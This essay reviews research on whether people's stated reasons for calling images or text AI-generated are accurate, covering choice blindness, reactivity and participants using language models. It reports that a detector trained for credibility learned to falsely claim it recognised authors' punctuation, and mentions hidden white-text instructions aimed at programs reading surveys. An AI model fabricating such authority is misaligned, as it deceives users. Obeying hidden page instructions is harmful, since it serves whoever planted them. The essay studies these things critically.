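The experiment shows that a fluent, detailed and confident reason may not describe what led to the choice. A coder in a labelling study therefore can't use those qualities to identify the true reasons. False reasons can come from what a person sees while explaining the choice, as the earrings were plainly visible in the photograph that the participant was holding.

The face-swap experiment doesn't show that people's reasons for their genuine choices were false. Two explanations can sound alike even if one comes from memory and the other from looking at the photograph. The participants also had a false belief about what they had chosen, unlike participants in an ordinary labelling study. Many of the choices may have been close. Scientific American's *When Free Choice Is an Illusion* reports that an independent group had judged the two women in a pair equally attractive. People might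 notice more swaps if they had strong reasons for choosing one face.

Researchers could adapt the trick by swapping the verdict instead of the picture. A participant answers "real", and the next screen reads "You answered 'AI'. What gave it away?" If most people overlooked the change and described faults in the portrait, this would show that people can produce the usual reasons from just a verdict and a picture. The researchers could then compare these reasons with those given by people who really did answer "AI" for the same portrait.

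### Choosing homes and films

*Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes* (Morris, Carlson and colleagues, 2025) provides the best recent evidence that people can report what influenced them. Participants made 100 choices, each between two homes to rent. A table described each home by nine attributes, such as size, kitchen quality and nearby traffic. Afterwards, participants rated how much weight they had given each attribute. The researchers estimated the actual weights from the 100 choices, much as in lens model studies, but separately for each person.

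The reported and estimated weights matched closely. The average correlation within a person was 0.80 in one experiment on homes, 0.86 in another, and 0.57 in an experiment on films, in which the attributes included plot and dialogue. About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations were still 0.75, 0.82 and 0.52 when such people were excluded. Decision scientists who read a description of the experiments on homes had predicted, on average, a correlation of only 0.44.

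Morris and colleagues also ran a harder version of the observer test than Nisbett and Bellows had used. Each observer saw all the choices that one participant had made, estimated that person's weights, and received a bonus for accuracy. Participants received no bonus, but their average correlation was still 0.17 higher than the observers' for homes and 0.25 higher for films. Participants therefore knew something that observers couldn't work out from the choices and general knowledge.

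This private knowledge might come from what people already knew about themselves, such as that they hate small homes, rather than from observing the choice as it happened. Morris and colleagues think such prior knowledge is unlikely to be the whole explanation, because people with more experience of choosing homes or films weren't more accurate, and observers with a similar background to the participant did no better than other observers. They acknowledge that they can't rule it out.

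People were less accurate about how they had combined the attributes. Between 35% and 47% correctly identified the method they had used, such as deciding by one attribute alone, compared with about 17% expected from random guessing.

These results refute the claim that people are generally ignorant of what influences their choices. But the task made reporting much easier than a labelling study does. The table listed every attribute and its value, so participants didn't have to work out that the kitchen might matter or find words for it. People judging a portrait have to notice the relevant feature first, and their reaction to the whole face may not divide into features at all. Morris and colleagues warn that influences may be harder to report when the attributes are less explicit.

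The participants also reported the weights they generally used across 100 choices. Someone could know that they usually care about earrings and still be wrong about why they called one portrait AI. The results are therefore more relevant to a checklist at the end of a session than to a typed reason for one item, although a checklist usually records only whether people used a cue, not how much. Morris and colleagues also asked people to describe their choices in their own words, but the published analysis covers only the ratings.

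### Brain responses and assigned labels

Two studies address parts of this dispute using AI content. *Are you for real?* (Moshel, Robinson and colleagues, 2022) compared people's verdicts on faces with electroencephalography (EEG), which measures the brain's electrical activity through electrodes on the scalp. One group classified faces as real or AI-generated and identified about 37% of the AI faces. Another group looked at the same faces without knowing that any were artificial, and a program that analysed their brain activity identified the AI faces about 54% of the time.

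The program had learned from examples with the correct answers, whereas the people had to decide for themselves what an AI face looks like. The people also tended to call real faces artificial and AI faces real, so they were responding to some difference between the two kinds of face but interpreting it the wrong way round, as viewers did in the study of StyleGAN2 faces by Miller and colleagues. The figures therefore don't support the conclusion that the brain detects AI faces without the person being aware of it.

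The program may also have responded to a difference that had no effect on anyone's verdict. To find an influence that people can't report, researchers would need to record brain activity and verdicts from the same people. They could then test whether the recordings predict someone's verdicts better than that person's stated reasons do.

The other study varied what people believed about the author. In *Label Over Logic*, Nahar, Tripto and colleagues (2026) had 505 people rate the logic of 32 comments on news articles. Half the comments contained a fallacy. The researchers told participants that the comments came from a human, an AI, a human with AI assistance or an AI with human assistance, or told them nothing about the author. They assigned these labels at random and used the same comments under each one, so the labels were independent of the text. People had written all the comments with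 AI assistance, so only that label was true.

The labels affected how people rated comments with a fallacy. On a five-point scale, these comments scored about 3.4 under the two labels that put a human first, 2.5 to 2.6 under the two that put AI first, and 2.4 without a label. Sound comments received similar ratings in every group. A participant asked to explain a high rating might well point to something in the argument, even though the same argument scored almost a point lower under a label that put AI first.

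At the end, participants described how they thought the comments had been written. They took "human with AI assistance" to mean that AI had polished a human's ideas, and "AI with human assistance" to mean that a human had refined an AI's ideas. Everyone had read comments from the same pool, so the comments' wording can't explain why the groups gave different accounts. Participants may just have been explaining what the labels meant to them, so their accounts don't prove that they saw different signs of authorship in the text.

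When participants in a labelling study answer "AI", they label the item themselves, and they may reinterpret it in light of that label when they write their reasons. To help measure this effect, researchers could show a photograph to people who haven't judged it, tell a random half that it is AI-generated and the other half that it is real, and ask both groups what shows this. If both groups cite a feature, such as lighting, equally often, that feature can support either verdict.

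### An observer test for AI content

When visitors to the website of Kamali and colleagues explained why images looked AI-generated, they mentioned anatomy far more often than any other kind of fault. In the simplest observer test, researchers would ask people who had never seen the images to guess how often such comments mention each kind of fault. If their guesses were roughly right, the pattern in the visitors' comments could have come from a widely shared belief that AI is bad at hands. The comments could still be true, but the pattern alone would be poor evidence that the visitors had found these faults in the images.

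A stronger version would test whether a person's own reasons predict their verdicts better than an outsider's guesses do:

1. A participant judges 200 portraits in which researchers have already measured cues such as mismatched earrings and smooth skin. She writes a reason for each of the first 100 verdicts.
2. One observer sees no portraits and lists what would probably make someone answer "AI".
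3. A second observer sees the first 100 portraits with the participant's verdicts, but not her reasons, and guesses why she gave each answer.
4. Coders sort all the reasons without knowing who wrote them. The researchers turn each set into weights for the measured cues, using the same rule for everyone, and predict the participant's next 100 verdicts.

A viewer's reasons must predict which portraits she will suspect next, because a phrase such as "too smooth" already reveals the verdict it accompanies.

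Suppose the first observer's list predicts 60 of the 100 new verdicts, while the second observer's guesses and the participant's own reasons each predict 66. Her reasons are informative, but no more so than the guesses of someone who only watched her answer. If her reasons predicted 74, she would seem to know something about her judgements that the second observer couldn't infer. One person's results would be too noisy to show this, so researchers would need to average over many participants and their observers. They should also pay the observers for accuracy, as Morris and colleagues did, because bored observers would guess less accurately and make the participants' reasons look better by comparison.

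If observers identified the influences on a judgement as accurately as the participants did, that wouldn't prove the participants had invented their reasons. The readers of the job application correctly described what influenced their ratings of intelligence, and the observers matched them only because those influences were obvious. Participants could also do better than observers without having observed how they formed their judgements, because they would know where they had looked and which faults they had missed.

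Miller and colleagues have already collected the verdicts, descriptions and face ratings for a smaller version. Researchers would only have to recruit observers, show each of them one participant's verdicts, and ask what the participant had based them on. Because the original participants gave their descriptions after all their verdicts, there would be no later verdicts to predict. Researchers could still test whether proportions, for example, had more influence on participants who said they had looked at proportions than on participants whose observers guessed that they had.

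## Does asking for reasons change the judgement, and are the words the participant's own?

The observer test assumes that people would have given the same verdicts if nobody had asked for reasons, and that they wrote those reasons themselves. Neither assumption is certain. Psychologists call it reactivity when having to report on a judgement changes it. If asking for reasons has this effect, a participant can accurately describe a verdict that they would not have reached without being asked.

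### Thinking aloud and explaining

*Do Procedures for Verbal Reporting of Thinking Have to Be Reactive?* (Fox, Ericsson and Best, 2011) combined 94 studies, with nearly 3,500 participants, that compared people who talked while doing a task with people who did it silently. When people only said aloud what they were thinking, the average effect on performance was a correlation of −0.03, indistinguishable from zero. When they had to describe or explain their thoughts, they did significantly better than the silent groups. Both kinds of talking tended to slow people down. The results fit Ericsson and Simon's theory, in which explaining makes people come up with information they would not otherwise have had in mind.

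Asking people for the reason behind a verdict is asking them to explain. But the meta-analysis covers reports that people gave during a task, while most labelling studies collect the reason after the verdict, so the request can affect only later verdicts. If it improved people's judgement, that would also be a problem, because the study would overestimate how well they judge images when nobody asks them why.

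### Describing a face

Putting something into words can also make people worse at a task. In 1990, Schooler and Engstler-Schooler reported that people who had written a description of a bank robber were about 25 percentage points less likely to pick him out of a line-up. They called this verbal overshadowing. Alogna, Attaya and colleagues (2014), in *Registered Replication Report*, repeated the experiment in many laboratories. Participants watched a 44-second video of a robbery. Some then spent five minutes describing the robber, while others listed countries and their capitals. By mistake, the first round of replications put the description earlier than the main original experiment had, so 22 of the 31 laboratories ran a second round with the original order:

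| When participants described the robber | Laboratories | Change in correct identifications (95% confidence interval) |
|---|---|---|
| Right after the video, 20 minutes before the line-up | 31 | −4.0 points (−7.2 to −0.9) |
| 20 minutes after the video, right before the line-up | 22 | −16.3 points (−20.5 to −12.1) |

The effect is real but depends heavily on timing. The delay before the description and the delay after it were changed together, so the results can't show which matters more.

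People who had described the robber were also more likely to say that he wasn't in the line-up, and less likely to pick the wrong man. Alogna and colleagues point out that describing him may have distorted participants' memory or made them less willing to pick anyone. In the terms used for labelling studies, the first would be a drop in sensitivity and the second a shift in criterion. The robber was in every line-up, so the data can't separate the two, but a labelling study can because it includes both real and AI-generated items.

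This effect may not be the same size for AI images. The robbery experiment tested memory, whereas people in most labelling studies can see the image while they judge it. The instructions were also unusually demanding, because participants had to describe all of a man's facial features and keep going for the full five minutes. Ericsson (2002) discusses verbal overshadowing within the same theory of verbal reports, but the procedures based on that theory encourage people to voice their thoughts freely.

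### How expecting the question could change a verdict

No published labelling study of AI content seems to have compared people who had to give reasons with people who didn't. Jakesch and colleagues came fairly close, because their participants explained just one verdict, halfway through the task. Researchers could compare the verdicts before and after that point, but since everyone had to explain one, any change could also come from practice or tiredness.

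Asking for reasons probably affects the judgement. Suppose a viewer knows she will have to write her reasons after every portrait. A mismatched earring is easier to write about than a vague impression that the face is wrong, so she may start checking earrings, teeth and backgrounds, and give less weight to her impression of the whole face. If she also has to click on the part of the image that decided her judgement, she has even more reason to look for a fault in one place. She may report accurately that she decided by the earrings, but her reasons would describe how people judge portraits when they expect to explain themselves, which may differ from how they judge them while scrolling through a news feed.

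Asking for reasons could also change participants' criterion for answering "AI". In the study by Li and colleagues, participants had to choose from a list of reasons only if they answered "AI", so that answer took more work. Participants in such a study who have only a weak suspicion may answer "real" to avoid the extra question, or because they think a suspicion they can't explain isn't worth reporting.

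Suppose a group would normally call 70 of 100 AI portraits and 40 of 100 real ones "AI". Because of the request, they switch to "real" on ten portraits of each kind:

| | "AI" answers on AI portraits | "AI" answers on real portraits | Correct overall | *d′* | *c* |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No reasons requested | 70% | 40% | 65% | 0.78 | −0.14 |
| Reasons requested | 60% | 30% | 65% | 0.78 | +0.14 |

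After the request for reasons, the group shifts from leaning towards "AI" to leaning towards "real", and 20 vague suspicions disappear from the data along with the verdicts. Accuracy and sensitivity stay the same, so a researcher who checked only those would conclude that the request had no effect.

Looking for faults to write about could also move the criterion the other way, by making people more suspicious of real photographs. Asking for a reason after either answer makes the work more equal but doesn't remove the problem, because a fault is easier to describe than the absence of one.

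### Measuring the effect of asking

Researchers could measure all of this by randomly assigning people to three groups that judge the same mix of real and AI portraits:

- The first group gives only verdicts.
- The second gives a verdict on each portrait and then a reason.
- The third writes down what it notices about each portrait and then gives a verdict.

The group that gives only verdicts should type something unrelated after each portrait, as the people who listed capitals did in the robbery experiment. Otherwise the other two groups would spend longer on the task and might get more tired.

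If the second group's verdicts differ from the first group's, expecting to give reasons, or having given them for earlier portraits, must have changed how people judge. If the third group differs from the second, it matters whether people put their reasons into words before they decide. Researchers should compare the groups' sensitivity and criterion, and which cues affect their verdicts. For example, they could show some people in each group a portrait with its earrings repaired. If the repair removed 5 "AI" verdicts per 100 viewers in the first group and 12 in the second, asking for reasons would have made the earrings matter more.

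Finding no significant difference wouldn't show that asking for reasons is harmless, because a small study can easily miss an effect. Godfroid and Spino (2015), in *Reconceptualizing Reactivity of Think-Alouds and Eye Tracking*, argue that this conclusion requires an equivalence test. Researchers decide in advance what difference would be too small to matter, then test whether the true difference lies within that range. Their study used such tests with 102 advanced learners of English, who read short texts silently, while thinking aloud, or with an eye tracker recording them. Thinking aloud didn't affect how well they understood the texts but slightly improved their recognition of made-up words they had read, so a procedure that leaves one outcome unchanged can still affect another.

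An equivalence test needs many participants. Suppose a difference of less than 0.1 in *d′* wouldn't matter, and individual values of *d′* have a standard deviation of 0.5. Researchers would then need about 430 people per group for an 80% chance of showing that two groups are equivalent, if they really are.

### Paid participants and language models

*Detecting The Corruption Of Online Questionnaires By Artificial Intelligence* (Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues, 2023) describes how researchers used to check that participants were human by asking them to justify an earlier answer in a few sentences, which a program that clicked at random couldn't do. Language models can write such justifications, so the check no longer works. Lebrun, Temtsin and colleagues found that people correctly judged whether a human or an AI had written an answer 76% of the time, and that automatic detectors were unusable.

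The first estimates of how often paid participants use language models date from 2023. *Artificial Artificial Artificial Intelligence* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and West, 2023) estimated that language models had helped to write 33–46% of 46 summaries of medical abstracts by workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk (MTurk), a marketplace for small online tasks. A month later, *Prevalence and prevention of large language model use in crowd work* (Veselovsky, Horta Ribeiro and colleagues, 2023) found a rate of about a third on Prolific, a platform for recruiting research participants. Summarising a dense abstract is tedious for people and easy for a model, so participants may have used models more than they would to write a sentence about a portrait.

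Newer estimates of how many participants use a model vary widely between platforms. In *A Penny for Your Prompts*, Xu and Malkin (2026) ran a five-minute survey about drones and privacy in July and August 2025. They flagged participants who admitted using a model, who copied survey text and pasted in at least ten words from elsewhere, or who pasted at least once per open question. They flagged 8% of 50 people on Prolific and 83.7% of 49 on MTurk. The true rates are unknown, because these criteria can miss people who retyped a model's answer and flag people who pasted in their own words from another program.

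Estimates of how many participants use a language model depend heavily on what is counted. Rilla, Werner and colleagues (2025), in *Recognising, Anticipating, and Mitigating LLM Pollution of Online Behavioural Research*, report that 45% of participants in a Prolific pilot study copied or pasted something on a page with an open question. That includes people who may only have looked up a word. Neither study involved judging images, and the rate may differ in a labelling study, because a participant would have to take a screenshot to show the model a portrait and could often just leave the field blank.

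### Why generated reasons name familiar tells

If a participant pastes only the question "Why does this portrait look AI-generated?" into a chatbot, the answer will be based on what people commonly write about AI portraits, such as odd hands, mismatched earrings and garbled backgrounds, and not on the portrait itself. If the participant uploads the portrait too, the answer may fit the image better, but it still describes what the model found, not what the participant noticed. It may also be formulaic. Kim and colleagues tested 19 models, and about half of the models' reasons mentioned over-smoothness.

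Generated answers can strongly influence a count of cues. In the survey by Xu and Malkin, flagged answers to one open question had a median of 31 words and four themes, compared with 12 words and one theme for the rest. They were also more similar to one another in meaning. Suppose 8 of 100 participants in a labelling study submit generated reasons that name four tells each, and the other 92 name one each. Those 8 would supply 32 of the 124 mentions, or 26%. At the rate found on MTurk, generated reasons would supply about 95% of the mentions. Intercoder agreement wouldn't reveal the problem, and might improve, because tidy sentences about well-known tells are easy to code.

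Some participants use a model only to improve their wording, which is more innocent but can still change how researchers code the answer. If the model turns "skin weird" into "the skin has an unnaturally smooth, waxy texture", a vague remark becomes a specific tell. Xu and Malkin count this as model use too, because researchers can't distinguish it from an answer the model wrote entirely.

### Countermeasures

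Asking people not to use AI is easy and probably helps. In the 2023 Prolific experiment by Veselovsky and colleagues, a direct request combined with showing the text as an image cut estimated use from 27.6% to 15.9%. Xu and Malkin flagged none of the 50 Prolific participants they asked to avoid AI, compared with 4 of the 50 they did not ask, but a difference this small could be due to chance.

Blocking copy and paste is riskier. When Xu and Malkin tried it on MTurk, they estimated that at least 27.5% of participants still used a language model, and 29.4% gave useless answers such as "yes" to open questions. Blocking also removes evidence that could help researchers identify generated answers. Xu and Malkin recommend allowing pasting but recording it, asking at the end whether people used AI, and adding simple open questions that models tend to answer differently from people. When they asked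 for the shape of a red ball, most flagged participants wrote "sphere" or "spherical", while most others wrote "round" or "circle".

Some participants may now hand the whole survey to an AI agent that controls the browser. In February 2026, Xu and Malkin tested three agents on versions of their survey. When the survey asked for answers without AI, the Claude and Gemini agents each refused all 30 times. Perplexity's agent completed it 7 times out of 30, but each time it chose the option saying it couldn't guarantee that it wouldn't use AI. Newer agents or more careful instructions could produce different results.

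Rilla and colleagues hid an instruction in white text that people couldn't see but a program reading the page could. This check caught 1.6% of participants in their main study, but several people who passed it and other checks still gave identical nonsensical answers. Rilla and colleagues also suggest collecting spoken answers, which are harder to fake but raise privacy concerns. They warn that drawing attention to language models can make participants more suspicious. In a labelling study, this suspicion could shift the criterion the study is meant to measure, so every group should get the same warning.

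Labelling studies allow another check, because researchers know what is in each image. They could include a few portraits that show no hands or earrings. A participant who complains about the fingers in such a portrait probably didn't get that reason from looking at it. Clicks can also help, since a reason about teeth shouldn't come with a click on the background.

### When researchers change the words

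A participant's own words can still change before they reach a coder. Translation affects tone, as with the Chinese reasons in the study by Tan and colleagues. A summary can remove the most important part of a reason. If a participant writes "the skin is odd, but I'd already decided because of the background", the summary "odd skin, strange background" omits that the background settled the judgement first. For the robbery experiment, laboratories outside English-speaking countries had the instructions translated back into English to check them. Researchers could do the same with a sample of reasons and have coders compare the codes for both versions.

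Expanding a comment changes it more than translating it, because someone has to supply the extra content. In May 2026, Creo and Ranganath (2026), in *Show, Don't TELL*, presented a detector called TELL that marks phrases in a text and explains why each suggests AI or human writing. Part of its training material came from comments by the expert readers whom Russell and colleagues studied. Creo and Ranganath used the comments on 100 articles, leaving out those of fewer than 50 words. They gave GPT-5.5 and GPT-5.4 an article, its label ("AI" or "human") and one reader's comment, which they called a hint. The model then had to:

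1. find the phrases in the article that the comment seemed to be about;
2. write an explanation for each phrase in the first person, imitating the reader's voice;
3. include a "mechanism", meaning an underlying cause that would make a human or an AI write that phrase;
4. score how strong the evidence was.

This produced 316 training examples. The model was instructed not to add tells that weren't in the comment, but also to spell out mechanisms that were only implicit in it. In the worked example in the instructions, the reader had called the description of bacteria as tasty "a funny contradiction" that they wouldn't expect from a machine. The expanded version adds "because AI lacks creativity", which the reader never wrote. The reader had also said that the article described the study's methods in detail. The expanded version attaches this to particular phrases, such as "all 302", and adds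 that an AI might have rounded the number.

GPT-5.5 wrote most of the training explanations by comparing a human text with an AI-edited version, not by starting from a reader's comment. It then explained one of the two texts without mentioning that it had seen the other. It was instructed to use phrases such as "I guess" and "I think". The training data also included the readers' original comments.

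In the next stage of training, another model rewarded TELL for credible explanations. TELL learned to add "this is a very common strong AI sign", and sometimes wrote that it recognised an author's punctuation from other texts. Training for credibility can therefore produce a convincing first-person account of something that never happened. Creo and Ranganath changed the scoring instructions to discourage both behaviours.

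### What the comparison with experts can't show

Creo and Ranganath then compared TELL's explanations with the readers' comments on the other 200 articles. Five language models ranked them by how convincing they were, and TELL's explanations ranked higher in 72.3% of the comparisons. But a model had first rewritten every human comment in TELL's style. This was meant to keep the five models from ranking TELL higher for its style alone, which was a sensible aim because language models tend to rate polished writing more highly.

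The rewriting was supposed to preserve the content, but the published example shows that it didn't always. One reader had noted that the article didn't call the professors doctors. The rewritten comment uses "instructors" instead of "professors". The judge ranked this comment last of six, partly for making claims about "instructors/doctors" that, according to the judge, weren't in the article. Another reader had written "Highlighted sentence, for e.g., is 40 words", apparently about a sentence they had highlighted themselves. In the rewritten comment, the article itself features "a highlighted line". We can't tell from one example how often such changes affected the ranking.

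The 72.3% therefore doesn't show that TELL's explanations are more convincing than what the experts actually wrote. It also doesn't show that people would find them more convincing, because all the judges were language models. Creo and Ranganath acknowledge they couldn't afford a human evaluation.

The expanded training examples have lost even more information about the readers. They can't show which phrases readers noticed, what theory of AI writing they held or how much weight they gave each phrase. If someone coded these examples, "AI lacks creativity" could end up in a chart of experts' reasons. Researchers who want to know how the experts judged should therefore code the original comments. The loss matters less for Creo and Ranganath's purpose, which is to give users such as professors evidence they can check in the text.

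Asking the readers to approve the expanded versions wouldn't fully solve the problem. They might accept and defend a plausible explanation that a model had added, as participants in the choice blindness experiment did with options they had not chosen.
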